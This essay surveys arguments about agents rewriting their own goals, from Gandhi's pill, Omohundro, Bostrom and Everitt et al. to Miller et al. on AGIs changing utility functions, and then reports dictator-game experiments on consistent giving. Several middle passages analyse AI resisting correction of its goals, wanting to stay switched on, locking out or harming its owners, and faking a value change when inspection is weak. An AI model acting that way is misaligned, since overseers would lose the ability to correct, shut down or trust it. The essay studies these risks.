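The puzzle of the artificial bodhisattva, a program without desires that works for everyone's awakening, comes from *Autonomy, utility, and desire; against consequentialism in AI design*. The essay separates three things that people may mean by an agent's goals. Desires are goals the agent represents internally and uses to plan. Empirical goals are those an observer would infer from watching the agent for a long time. Reflective goals are those the agent might settle on if it could revise its own goals. The essay argues that a utility function too complex for the agent to store, or to compute in the time it has, can't be its desire. But the function could still be its empirical goal, if the agent is built and placed in the world so that it acts as though it had that desire. The essay compares this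 to Buddhist writings about enlightened beings who act with spontaneous compassion.

The distinction between desires and empirical goals is a good one, but it has little to do with complexity. A bacterium that swims towards sugar fits a very simple utility function, but presumably doesn't store it. An agent can also hold a goal that it could never fully compute. For example, a chess player wants to reach positions from which she can force a win, though nobody can work out all of them. Similarly, "the awakening of all beings" is short enough to remember, however hard it is to bring about.

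The function that describes what an agent does also doesn't need to be very long. Suppose a program is $n$ bits long, including everything in its memory at the start, and doesn't act at random. The function $U$ defined above can run a copy of the program to check whether each act in a history is the one the program would have produced, so describing $U$ takes about $n$ bits plus a short checking routine. Other functions that fit the same behaviour might be far too long for the program to hold, but one of about the program's own length always exists. The essay finally locates the bodhisattva's goals in the logic of the agent and its environment together. That doesn't affect the calculation, because the program still determines how the agent responds to whatever the environment presents.

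Abram Demski's 2020 essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* raises a different doubt, about whether an agent needs to compute utilities from complete descriptions of the world. He prefers a theory developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent values events directly. The value of an event is the average value of the ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities. In one of Demski's examples, the utility is 1 if someone ever presses a button and 0 if no one ever does. However long the button goes unpressed, someone might still press it later, so no program can determine by watching that the utility is 0.

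A bodhisattva's vow has the same form if its utility is 1 when all beings eventually awaken and 0 when they never do. Suppose she thinks universal awakening has a 3 per cent chance if she teaches in one valley and a 2 per cent chance if she teaches in another. Teaching in the first valley then has a value of 0.03 and teaching in the second has a value of 0.02, so she goes to the first without computing the utility of a whole history. If these values are inside her and guide her plans, then she has desires by the first essay's definition, even though the utility function behind the values isn't computable.

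An artificial bodhisattva without desires would therefore have to act compassionately without consulting any such values, which seems possible. One nurse may see a child slip and work out that she should catch it, while another reaches out before thinking. The same utility function fits both nurses' behavior. But if they were programs that could rewrite themselves, they might behave quite differently, because only the first has a goal she could use to judge the change.

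## Models of agents that can rewrite their own goals

A nurse who uses a goal to work out that she should catch a falling child can also use it to decide whether to keep that goal. Most people can ignore this second question because they can't directly edit what they care about. A program that can read and write its own code might be able to edit its goals. Researchers have studied such programs mainly through thought experiments and proofs, which can establish what an agent of a given design would do to its goals, but not how likely anyone is to build one.

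### Gandhi and the pill

The standard example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Suppose Gandhi doesn't want people to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. *Preference stability* explains that he will refuse the pill if he knows what it does. He expects that taking it would lead him to murder people, and he now thinks this would be bad, even though his later self would approve.

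The argument assumes only that Gandhi cares about what happens later and can predict the pill's effects. It applies equally to a miser offered a pill that would make him generous, since he foresees himself giving his money away.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, applied this reasoning to machines. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have certain tendencies, such as protecting their own utility functions, unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books and then acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at the suggestion of an arsonist. The agent would then work against everything it used to want, so it has good reason to think carefully before altering its own code.

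Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity and restricts it to final goals, since an agent will routinely revise its plans for reaching them. He suggests that it may matter more than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself or move to another machine doesn't need any particular copy to survive, as long as something continues to pursue its goals. Similarly, an altruist with no special concern for herself would step aside for a successor who would do more for the same people. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to study how agents with randomly picked desires would tend to choose, and he also found a bias towards preserving desires.

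Bostrom lists four kinds of exception. An agent might change its goals to make an impression on others who can observe them, or because others care what its goals are. It might delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will probably never affect a decision. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

Many people who take up a contemplative practice seem to have a goal of this last kind, but it's easy to confuse with wanting compassion as a means. Someone who already wants less suffering in the world may cultivate compassion because she thinks it will make her more helpful. She would give it up if it only distressed her. Someone else may want to be compassionate for its own sake, and would take a pill that made him so even if it helped nobody. Once the practice has worked, both care about other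 people directly, and by Gandhi's reasoning they then have a reason to stay that way. This doesn't mean that self-modification favours compassion in general, because a person could equally well want to become ruthless.

Bostrom's everyday example of a willing change of goals is someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

### Three ways of judging a change

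In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument for goal preservation into a mathematical model and looked for the conditions under which the argument fails. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will have at the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these utilities, multiplying each by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 once for every step of delay, so that earlier utilities count for more.

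An agent's behaviour then depends on how it estimates the value $Q$ of a choice. Write $u_t$ for its present utility function, $u_{t+1}$ for the one it is about to adopt, and $V$ for the value of everything that comes after this step. The paper compares three rules:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:} \quad & Q = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,] \\
\text{ignorant:} \quad & Q = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t + \gamma V^{\pi}\,] \\
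\text{realistic:} \quad & Q = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\,]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's current way of choosing actions, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is its way of choosing them after the change. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Ignorant and realistic agents both judge the whole future by their current utility function. But an ignorant agent predicts that it will keep acting as it does today, however it changes its code, while a realistic agent predicts that a new goal will change how it acts.

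Suppose a program searches for survivors after earthquakes. Its utility for each day is the proportion of trapped people it saves, usually 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.9, 0.6 a day is worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$ in total. This morning the program discovers that it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It would then have no reason to search, so we assume it would finish today's work and save nobody from tomorrow onwards.

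| How the program judges | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps it |

The new function gives every day a perfect score, so the hedonistic program values the change at $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The ignorant program predicts that it will go on saving people either way, so it values the two options equally. The realistic program correctly predicts that it would save people only today if it adopted the new function.

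Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Under the hedonistic rule, no policy does better than one that keeps setting the utility function to 1. Under the ignorant rule, changes to the agent's own code don't affect the value of a choice, so an ignorant agent may wreck itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every policy it later adopts will be equally good by its original utility function. Bill Hibbard had proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent of this kind won't change its utility function, but he assumed that it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agent can break ties in any way and still makes only harmless changes, such as ones that speed up its calculations.

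They admit that it is nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well as judged by their original goals. The result is useful because it lists what a designer has to get right. An altruistic program will keep its altruism if it judges the future by its present goals and knows what its modifications will do. The model assumes that the agent has this knowledge. A less capable program might value lives very highly and still lose that goal in a botched upgrade.

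The theorem also applies when the designers have written the wrong utility function, so a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct the error. If such an agent learns what people want by altering its utility function, it will have a reason to stop learning. Stuart Russell's household robot avoids this second problem because what it learns about its owner changes only its beliefs.

Suppose an egoist wants his own desires satisfied. He longs for fame, and on most days he gets about 60 per cent of what he wants. He could take a pill that would leave him wanting only what he already has. If fame is his final goal, he will refuse the pill because he would stop working for fame after taking it. The realistic rescue program keeps its goal for the same reason. But if his final goal is to satisfy whatever desires he has at any given time, the pill is worth 10 to him and going without it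 is worth 6. He isn't making the hedonistic agent's mistake, because he judges the pill by his present goal and correctly foresees that taking it is the best way to achieve that goal.

The theorem doesn't cover him, because Everitt and colleagues assume that no utility function depends on how the agent has modified itself. Omohundro gives a similar example about chess. A robot that wants to maximize the register that counts its wins can increase the number without playing, but a robot that wants to win games can't get what it wants that way.

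A teacher who recommends detachment because it makes people content is offering the egoist this pill, and the egoist has a selfish reason to take it. By the same reasoning, an altruist who wants *other* people's desires satisfied, whatever those desires are, would do best to give everyone the pill. Most altruists wouldn't, which suggests that they want particular things for people, such as health or freedom, rather than satisfaction as such.

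### Giving up a goal without failing at it

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality. But they argue that an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by abandoning a goal, because by the time the goal goes unmet, the agent no longer has it.

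In the online discussion of the paper, a critic adapts one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next day she no longer cares about the wall, so she does nothing irrational by leaving it half finished. But the critic argues that she was irrational earlier, when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew that she wouldn't get one. Southan answers that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but that means-rationality doesn't forbid giving it up.

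Another participant put the disagreement in symbols. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$ and $V_t$ the agent's values at that time. An agent could maximise either of these sums:

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t).$$

The sum on the left applies today's values to every later time, as Gandhi does. The sum on the right applies the values the agent has at each of those times, so an agent that maximised it would immediately give itself very easy goals, as the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues does. Southan replies that his argument isn't about hedonistic agents. He claims only that AI systems wouldn't be irrational to change their goals, not that they will.

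Southan also asks why an altruist, an egoist and an AI that wants to destroy buildings should all protect their goals. The altruist's case is simple to explain. Gandhi wants people not to be killed, and his utility function ranks outcomes by what happens to them, regardless of whether he still cares. Taking the pill would be a mistake simply because he would be choosing an outcome that he ranks lower.

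The argument does seem right about other goals. Derek Parfit observed that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I may want this only if I still feel like swimming then, in which case nothing is lost if the desire goes away.

Such goals may be the best model yet of holding a goal lightly, but they are hard to write down as a utility function. Suppose a woman plans to run a marathon and wants to finish it only if she still cares about it on the day. Her utility is 1 if she cares and finishes, 0 if she cares and fails, and $c$ if she no longer cares. If $c$ is 0.5, she has a reason to get rid of the goal whenever her chance of finishing is below one half, and a reason to protect it whenever her chance is higher. She would be indifferent to keeping the goal only if $c$ equaled her chance of finishing and changed with it as she trained.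 The participant who wrote out the two sums also said that AI researchers have tried to describe systems that are indifferent to changes in their goals, but haven't yet found a satisfying way to do it.

### What detached agents would do to themselves

If an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it is also indifferent between all changes to itself. It has no reason to rewrite itself or to resist if someone else does, so its indifference lasts only until something changes its goals.

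The rescue program would become such an agent by giving itself a utility of 1 whatever happened. But Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that does this may care very much about staying switched on, so that it keeps receiving the maximum utility. Whether it does depends on details they leave open. The program has no reason to resist being turned off if its new function gives 1 to every possible future, including those in which it is off, but it has a strong incentive to keep running if the function gives 1 only for the days on which it is running.

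The nun who cares about everyone's suffering except her own has a utility function that isn't constant, so she would protect her values as Gandhi does. She would refuse a pill that made her put her own comfort first, because she would then do less for other people.

An agent whose goal is to have no goals achieves it by getting rid of that goal. Omohundro mentions a utility function equal to the total future time during which the agent's stored utility function is zero. An agent with this function does best by setting the stored function to zero. Omohundro calls the case obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build such a system, but the goal resembles that of the monks in Ānanda's story, who use desire to abandon desire.

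But an agent whose goal is to have no goals isn't detached until it succeeds. Suppose a program wants to be without goals for as long as possible, and there is a 20 per cent chance that its owners will later give it a new one. It has a reason to lock them out before deleting its goals, and perhaps to harm them. Its desire to have no goals motivates it as any other goal would, which seems to support the Buddha's warning about craving for non-existence.

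In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system could still do useful work if people agreed to shut it down in return. It would have little reason to gather resources or defend itself, and if it became able to escape human control, it would probably shut itself down, which would alert its developers. It might behave badly to make people shut it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can deal with this.

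A system that seeks shutdown, which may seem detached, has an ordinary utility function that assigns 1 to being shut down and 0 to continuing to run. Gandhi's reasoning also applies to this system, which would refuse a change that made it want to keep running because it would then do so.

The monk who has no preference between teaching 30 children and nursing the sick might have a reason to become less detached. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out the familiar argument that other people can exploit anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives an argument that doesn't depend on an exploiter. It models an agent with preferential gaps as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any change they dislike. All the members can gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

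We can give the monk's two utility functions a committee member each. Suppose he will soon have the chance to change posts. The change will be worth 5 to one member and −1 to the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who gains. With vetoes, he always stays where he is. If he binds himself to accept, each member can expect

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 5 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-1) = 2.$$

Both members would therefore vote to turn him into someone whose single utility function is the sum of theirs and whose preferences have no gaps.

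But the monk can get this benefit without rewriting his preferences. He only has to plan to accept and then carry out the plan, just as he could refuse a class of 29 because he had earlier given up a class of 30. He might need to rewrite his preferences if he couldn't trust himself to follow the plan. Closing some gaps also wouldn't benefit him by his present preferences. If he made himself prefer nursing in a straight choice between his two posts, he would lose 5 on one function and gain 4 on the other, so he has no preference between closing that gap and leaving it open.

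### Egoism and the meaning of "me"

The goal of a shutdown-seeking program is its own shutdown. If someone has copied the program to a second machine, it isn't clear whether switching off one machine would achieve that goal. The same problem arises for egoists, whose goals also refer to themselves.

The philosopher David Lewis explained in 1979 why thoughts about oneself are special. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither knows which god he is. They lack knowledge about themselves, of the kind one expresses with "I", and this can't be another fact about the world because they already know all of those.

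Desires can refer to oneself in the same way. If the manna god is selfish and wants to be warm, he can't work out from a complete description of the world which mountain he should hope will warm up. A god who wants everyone to be warm doesn't need to know which god he is.

In his 2011 essay *Where do selfish values come from?*, the computer scientist Wei Dai described three ways to build a selfish agent. Its goal could concern its own perceptions. Its designers could write a detailed description of that particular agent into a fixed utility function. Or it could begin by caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stop caring about anybody who hasn't observed the same thing. Dai argued that only an agent with a fixed description would be content not to modify itself, and that people aren't born with such descriptions of themselves.

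Copying makes the difficulty easy to see. Suppose an egoist is about to enter a machine that will make two people out of her, one in a room on the left and one in a room on the right. The person on the left will find a button that costs her 1 unit of welfare and gives the person on the right 10. Beforehand, the egoist has no reason to identify with one of them more than the other, so she counts each as half of her future. Pressing the button is then worth

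$$\tfrac12 \cdot (-1) + \tfrac12 \cdot 10 = 4.5,$$

and she hopes that the person on the left will press it. But once that person sees which room she is in, the benefit goes to somebody else, and she leaves the button alone.

If the egoist could rewrite her values before entering the machine, she would have a selfish reason to make herself care about both of the people she will become. Gandhi keeps his values because he judges changes to them by his present goals, but the same test leads her to change hers. An altruist has no need to change her values, because she thinks before the copying, after it, and in either room that pressing the button does 9 units of good on balance.

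This makes egoism less stable than altruism in one respect, but it doesn't turn egoists into altruists. It gives an egoist a reason to care about her copies, but not about strangers. She could also make the change by writing a fixed description of herself into her goals. Wei Dai noticed that someone who decided that narrowing her concern had been a mistake could undo each narrowing in turn, and if she undid them all, she would care about everyone again. He didn't claim that people ought to do this, only that selfishness may raise as many philosophical problems as altruism.

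Unselfish goals, such as Hans's refusal to be the one who kills or a parent's love for *her* child, can also be self-centred in Lewis's sense. If a machine copied Hans, he would have to decide whether he could let the other Hans kill. Impartial goals have the advantage in stability, but not all unselfish goals are impartial.

### Choosing a conscience

The cases so far involve agents who rewrite themselves in private. When others can see the result, even a thoroughly selfish agent might want better values. The economist Robert Frank made this point in a 1987 paper, *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?*

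He answered that a selfish person might choose to have a conscience, provided others could detect it. Suppose two honest partners earn 4 each from a business venture. A cheat with an honest partner gets 6 and leaves the partner with nothing, and two cheats get 2 each. If nobody can tell who is honest, cheats always do better. But suppose anyone can pay 1 to detect honesty from a person's face. Honest people who pay can then find each other and end up with 3 each, while the cheats can only partner with each other and get 2, so a selfish person who could choose his character would choose to be honest.

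This reward for honesty shrinks as more people become honest. An honest person who doesn't look gets 4 times the proportion of honest people, which is more than 3 once that proportion exceeds three quarters. People then stop looking, cheats do well again, and the population settles at around three quarters honest. Honest people and cheats can therefore coexist in Frank's model too.

Frank's chooser adopts a genuine conscience for selfish reasons. He will now return a lost wallet when nobody is watching, because he wants to. He will then refuse to give up his conscience, by the same reasoning as Gandhi's.

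Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, extend this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason about more or less anything. They argue that an AGI would change its utility function if it expected to do better as measured by its current one. It would usually expect this only if it cared how other agents would treat it and those agents could observe at least part of its utility function.

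In one story, a program wants only paperclips, and its makers are afraid of it. To put numbers on this, suppose the program could make 100 paperclips, but there is a 90 per cent chance that its makers will switch it off first, so it can expect to make 10. If it visibly gives half the weight in its utility function to its makers' welfare, they will let it run and it will make 50, so it should change. It could also pretend to change, though in the story it isn't yet clever enough to risk this. If the chance of getting caught is $q$, pretending yields an expected $100(1-q)$ paperclips, which is better than 50 whenever $q$ is below one half. Whether the program acquires some real concern for people therefore depends on how well its makers can inspect it.

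A selfless agent could be under pressure to change in the opposite direction. Suppose kidnappers know that an altruist will pay any ransom to save a life. She might do more good by making herself unwilling to pay and letting everyone know it, so that kidnappers have no reason to take hostages. Omohundro made a similar point about revenge. An agent that visibly values retaliation, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, may never need to retaliate. So compassion can give an agent reason to become less compassionate, and if the deterrent fails, the agent will do things its earlier self would have hated.

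Miller and colleagues show that being unable to lie can also hurt an AGI. Suppose an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and only raid the fields if they are unsure. Say that the AGI loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows that the AGI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence will reveal that the castle is weak. It therefore loses 10 half the time, or 5 on average. An AGI known to lie can't convince attackers either way, so they always raid the fields and it loses only 2.

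They also describe how an agent could go wrong through a series of reasonable changes. A paperclip maximiser allies itself with a thumbtack maximiser, and each agrees to care equally about both things. Then a third AGI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its values. They accept, because the extra thumbtacks make this worthwhile by their new, mixed values. The original paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although it agreed to each step. It could have prevented this by including in its first change a rule against any later change that was worse by its original goal. An altruist who adopts other goals for the sake of an alliance would want the same safeguard, but her allies might trust her less if her old goals kept that much control.

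How much an agent changes its goals depends on its environment, and Miller and colleagues distinguish three. An AGI that is far more powerful than everyone else can ignore what they think and keep its goals. One that has to deal with a few powerful agents will probably make some changes. In the third environment, which they call hyper-competitive, many AGIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive. Falling even slightly behind could be fatal, and they don't coordinate to limit the competition. If devoting a larger proportion $p$ of its utility function to influencing others brings an agent more resources, competition will push $p$ towards 1. The survivors might then all have nearly the same utility function.

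Miller and colleagues stress that this convergence is only a possibility. For example, if aggressive agents do well against passive ones and badly against each other, both kinds will persist. A remnant of each agent's original goal would probably also survive.

In the published reviews of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, one reviewer asked why an agent would ever need to change its goals when it could change its behaviour instead. An agent that wants paperclips could act as though it cared about people if that produced more paperclips, without changing what it wants. Miller and colleagues replied with the example of a villain who holds a gun to your head, reads your utility function with a brain scanner and will shoot unless you change it. The reviewer accepted the example but doubted that it proved anything general.

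This objection is serious because many deals don't require anyone to change what they want. A commenter on an online essay by erratio imagines that Alex paints well but values only music, while Beth composes well but values only paintings, and suggests that they will want to trade values. But they could just agree that he will paint and she will compose. Trading values helps only if they can't trust each other to keep that agreement, and even then, without a scanner or something like it, neither could be sure that the other's values had really changed.

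Threats are somewhat different, since a person who gives in may have nothing to offer except obedience. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes defeated military systems that accept changes preserving some of their original goals because the alternative is destruction. The victor still has to be able to check the change.

Another reviewer raised updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the plan it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. Such an agent keeps promises and refuses to pay ransoms without changing its goals. The reviewer thought that an agent who understood this would prefer to adopt the theory, and that this might undermine the whole argument. Miller and colleagues chose not to discuss the objection. Updateless decision theory would also help the egoist in front of the copying machine. If she could rely on both her successors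 to follow the plan she would have chosen beforehand, the one on the left would press the button and remain an egoist.

The same reviewer doubted that agents' goals would converge, because the many strategic reasons for changing a utility function might drive those goals further apart or keep them changing forever. If agents merge their goals by averaging them, each agent's original concerns are diluted, but the total concern for each goal may stay about the same. An altruist who joined such a bargain would care less about people than before, while her partners would care more. Miller and colleagues added a short section on this "conservation of preferences" and admitted that it is somewhat at odds with the spirit of their conclusion.

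The reviewer was also puzzled by the hyper-competitive case, because agents that all ended up with the same utility function should be able to cooperate, which would end the competition that had made them alike. Miller and colleagues replied that this depends on what the shared function contains. Agents that all value paperclips can work together, but agents that each value their own survival have incompatible goals despite sharing a formula, like two people who both want the last seat in a lifeboat.

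## Experiments with givers and meditators

The preferences of Hans, the nun and the monk in the earlier examples were chosen to suit the argument. Real givers may choose less consistently, and if their choices are inconsistent enough, no utility function will fit them. Experiments can test whether ordinary givers choose consistently when a few dollars are at stake. They can't show what a perfect altruist or an awakened person would choose, though some researchers have tested people who train in compassion or who deny that they have a lasting self.

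### Looking for cycles in generosity

Much of this research uses the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money between herself and an anonymous stranger who has no say. A single division can't reveal an inconsistency, so experimenters ask for several and vary how much the giver gives up for each dollar the stranger receives. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 economics students to divide tokens on eight or eleven different budgets. A token was worth more points to the student on some budgets and more to the stranger on others. Each point was worth ten cents, and students were paid for one randomly chosen decision.

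Two of the budgets, each with 40 tokens, show what an inconsistent giver would look like. On the first, a token is worth 3 points if the student keeps it and 1 if she passes it on. The second reverses these values. Suppose she makes the choices in the table, which lists her own points first and the stranger's second.

| Budget | Tokens kept | Result | She could also have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep at 3, pass at 1 | 5 | (15, 35) | (45, 25) |
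| Keep at 1, pass at 3 | 35 | (35, 15) | (25, 45) |

On the first budget she turned down (45, 25), which is better for both people than (35, 15). If she likes more money for each of them, she must prefer (15, 35) to (35, 15). But on the second budget she turned down (25, 45), which is better for both people than (15, 35), so by the same reasoning she must prefer (35, 15) to (15, 35). No utility function that rises with both amounts can produce both choices.

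Cycles can also run through more than two choices. Suppose a student chose A when she could afford C, and chose C when she could afford B. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) then rules out her choosing B on a budget where A would have left her with tokens to spare, and it rules out longer cycles in the same way. The economist Sydney Afriat showed that a finite set of choices on budgets like these obeys GARP if and only if some utility function that rises with both amounts could have produced it. Choices can fail this test because Andreoni and Miller decided beforehand that an outcome would be two amounts of money and nothing else. Without such a restriction, some utility function could be found to fit any behaviour.

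Afriat also proposed an index of how serious a violation is. On the first budget, the result (35, 15) would have cost only $35/3 + 15 \approx 26.7$ of the 40 tokens, and (15, 35) would have cost the same on the second. The contradiction goes away only if we shrink both budgets to two thirds of their size, so the student in the table has an index of 0.67. Someone who never violates GARP has an index of 1.

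Of the 176 real students, 18 broke at least one version of the axiom. For 14 of them, a tiny change in their choices would have removed the conflict, and only 3 had an index below 0.95. Andreoni and Miller conclude that a utility function can account for the choices of more than 98 per cent of their subjects. The 40 students who always kept everything raise this figure slightly, because such choices automatically satisfy the axiom. Of the other 136, 133 had an index of at least 0.95.

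The students didn't agree about what to do with the money. Write $s$ for the student's own payoff and $o$ for the stranger's. Three simple functions fit 76 of the students exactly, and Andreoni and Miller sorted the rest by which of the three came closest. (The halves in the table come from one student who was equally close to two of them.)

| Type of giver | Utility function | Exact fit | Exact or closest fit |
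|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | $s$ | 40 | 83 |
| Equalises payoffs | $\min(s, o)$ | 25 | 53.5 |
| Maximises the total | $s + o$ | 11 | 39.5 |

On the first budget, an equaliser passes 30 tokens, which gives both people 30 points, while a student who wants the largest total keeps all 40 tokens and gets 120 points. The total-maximiser looks selfish here, but she gives everything away on the second budget. If we measure people's utilities in money, she is Harsanyi's observer with equal weights. The equaliser isn't, because she is indifferent to a gain for the richer person that doesn't change what the poorer one gets.

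The functions fitted to the giving experiment also roughly predict how often people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. They imply cooperation in 6 to 22 per cent of rounds, and in an earlier study by the same two economists, people cooperated in about 20 per cent.

The last group of 34 students answered a different kind of question, which tested the assumption that people like more money for everyone. A student might learn, for example, that she would get 10 points and the stranger 130, and then decide how many cents, from 0 to 10, each point should be worth. Eight students chose less than 10 cents at least once, usually when the stranger was ahead, and so gave up their own money to make the stranger poorer. Four of the eight still made choices that fit a utility function, but one that can fall as the stranger gets richer.

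Eight budgets give people few chances to contradict themselves. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, had 76 Berkeley undergraduates make 50 choices each by clicking on a graph of the possible payoffs. Only 8 of them never violated GARP, and none of those 8 ever gave anything away.

Most violations were small, however. The index was above 0.90 for 54 of the 76 students and above 0.95 for 41. For comparison, Fisman and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who chose at random on 50 budgets. Their average index was 0.60, and only 12 of the 25,000 reached 0.90. When the simulated people faced only 8 budgets, their average index was 0.91, so the near-perfect scores in Andreoni and Miller's study are weaker evidence of consistent choice.

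Twenty of the Berkeley students behaved perfectly selfishly. If they all scored above 0.90, then so did 34 of the 56 givers, about 60 per cent. A utility function is therefore a good approximation for most of these givers and a poor one for a large minority. It's hard to tell whether the minority had unstable values or just got bored.

Fisman and colleagues then estimated a separate utility function for each of 45 students, leaving out those who were very inconsistent or almost entirely selfish. They used the form

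$$U = \left[\alpha s^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, o^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight a student gives to her own payoff. When $\rho$ is 1, she cares about the weighted total. As $\rho$ becomes very negative, she cares more and more about whoever has less. By these estimates, 24 students leaned towards a larger total and 16 towards smaller differences, and the other 5 were in between.

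Someone who gives half her money to a stranger might still treat two strangers very unequally. In the published version of the research, *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) added budgets to be divided among three people, to separate how a person trades off her own money against others' from how she makes trade-offs among those others. Harsanyi's weights concern both kinds of trade-off, but only trade-offs among others matter for an observer with no stake of her own.

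In all these experiments, people chose between sums of money that they knew for certain. GARP concerns only the order in which someone ranks such sums, so a person could pass with an index of 1 and still have no expected-utility representation. Only her choices between gambles could show whether she has one.

### Giving away chances

Diamond's altruist would rather toss a coin to decide which of two people gets a dose of medicine than choose one of them directly. Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher (2013), in *On the Difference between Social and Private Goods*, looked for a similar preference in people whose own money was at stake. Their subjects could take more money for themselves, take less so that somebody else got more, or let a coin decide between the two.

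If a person ranks gambles by expected utility over the two payoffs, she can't prefer flipping the coin to both of the options it decides between. She might flip it if she is exactly indifferent between them, but few people should be. Yet 28 per cent of the subjects flipped it, and the same share chose to take less money. Other subjects faced the same decision with a coffee mug in place of the other person's gain, and only 6 per cent of them flipped the coin.

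Sandroni and colleagues got similar results when flipping the coin cost money, which they take to rule out indifference as a full explanation. The results were also similar when the recipient was a charity that knew nothing about the choice. This suggests that people weren't flipping the coin just to look good to the recipient.

Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, let people choose how much of a chance to give. They recruited 152 students and put them in pairs, and in one task only one member of each pair could win a prize of ten dollars. The dictator had 100 tokens, each worth one percentage point of the chance to win. If she gives the other person a share $x$ of the chance, her expected utility is

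$$(1-x)\,u(\text{I win}) + x\,u(\text{the other person wins}).$$

If she would even slightly rather win the prize herself, every token she gives away lowers this number, so she should give none. If she would rather the other person won, she should give all 100. Sharing the chance makes sense only if she has no preference about who wins.

In the experiment, 43 per cent of the dictators gave some of the chance away, and 16 per cent gave exactly half. The same people were only slightly more generous when they divided ten dollars directly, with 50 per cent giving something and 22 per cent giving half. Those who gave more money also tended to equalise the chances more in the games with risk.

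The proportion who behave as Diamond predicted is therefore 16 per cent if we count only equal chances, 28 per cent if we count coin flips in the other experiment, and 43 per cent if we count any sharing of the chance. But all these subjects had something to lose by being fair, unlike Diamond's altruist, who was choosing between two other people. The figures may well understate how many people would toss a coin between two strangers.

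Brock and colleagues suggest that people care partly about how fair the outcomes are and partly about how fair the chances are. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two payoffs and $u$ measures how good a division is, a simple version of this idea is

$$W = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[u(c_1, c_2)] + (1-\gamma)\, u(\mathbb{E}[c_1], \mathbb{E}[c_2]).$$

The first term is ordinary expected utility. The second applies $u$ to the average payoffs, as though each person received their average. Suppose the prize is 100 points and a dictator's $u$ is her own payoff minus 0.8 times the gap between the two people's payoffs. If she keeps the whole chance, both terms are $100 - 80 = 20$. If she gives away half of it, the first term is $\frac12 \cdot 20 + \frac12 \cdot (-80) = -30$ and the second is 50, because each person gets 50 points on average. With $\gamma = \frac14$, sharing the chance equally is worth $-7.5 + 37.5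 = 30$, more than 20, so she shares it. With $\gamma = \frac12$, sharing is worth only 10, so she keeps the whole chance.

This version can't be quite right either. When $u$ has this form, a dictator who gives anything should give exactly half, but about 27 per cent of the dictators gave some other share. A curved function could probably fit their choices better.

In another task, the dictator received guaranteed money for the tokens she kept, while the tokens she passed on gave the other person a chance at a prize. People gave less in this task than in the ordinary game, although the average payoffs were the same. Brock and colleagues infer that people must care about more than fair chances. They also mention another possible explanation, that a selfish dictator can blame bad luck because the other person might get nothing even from a generous one.

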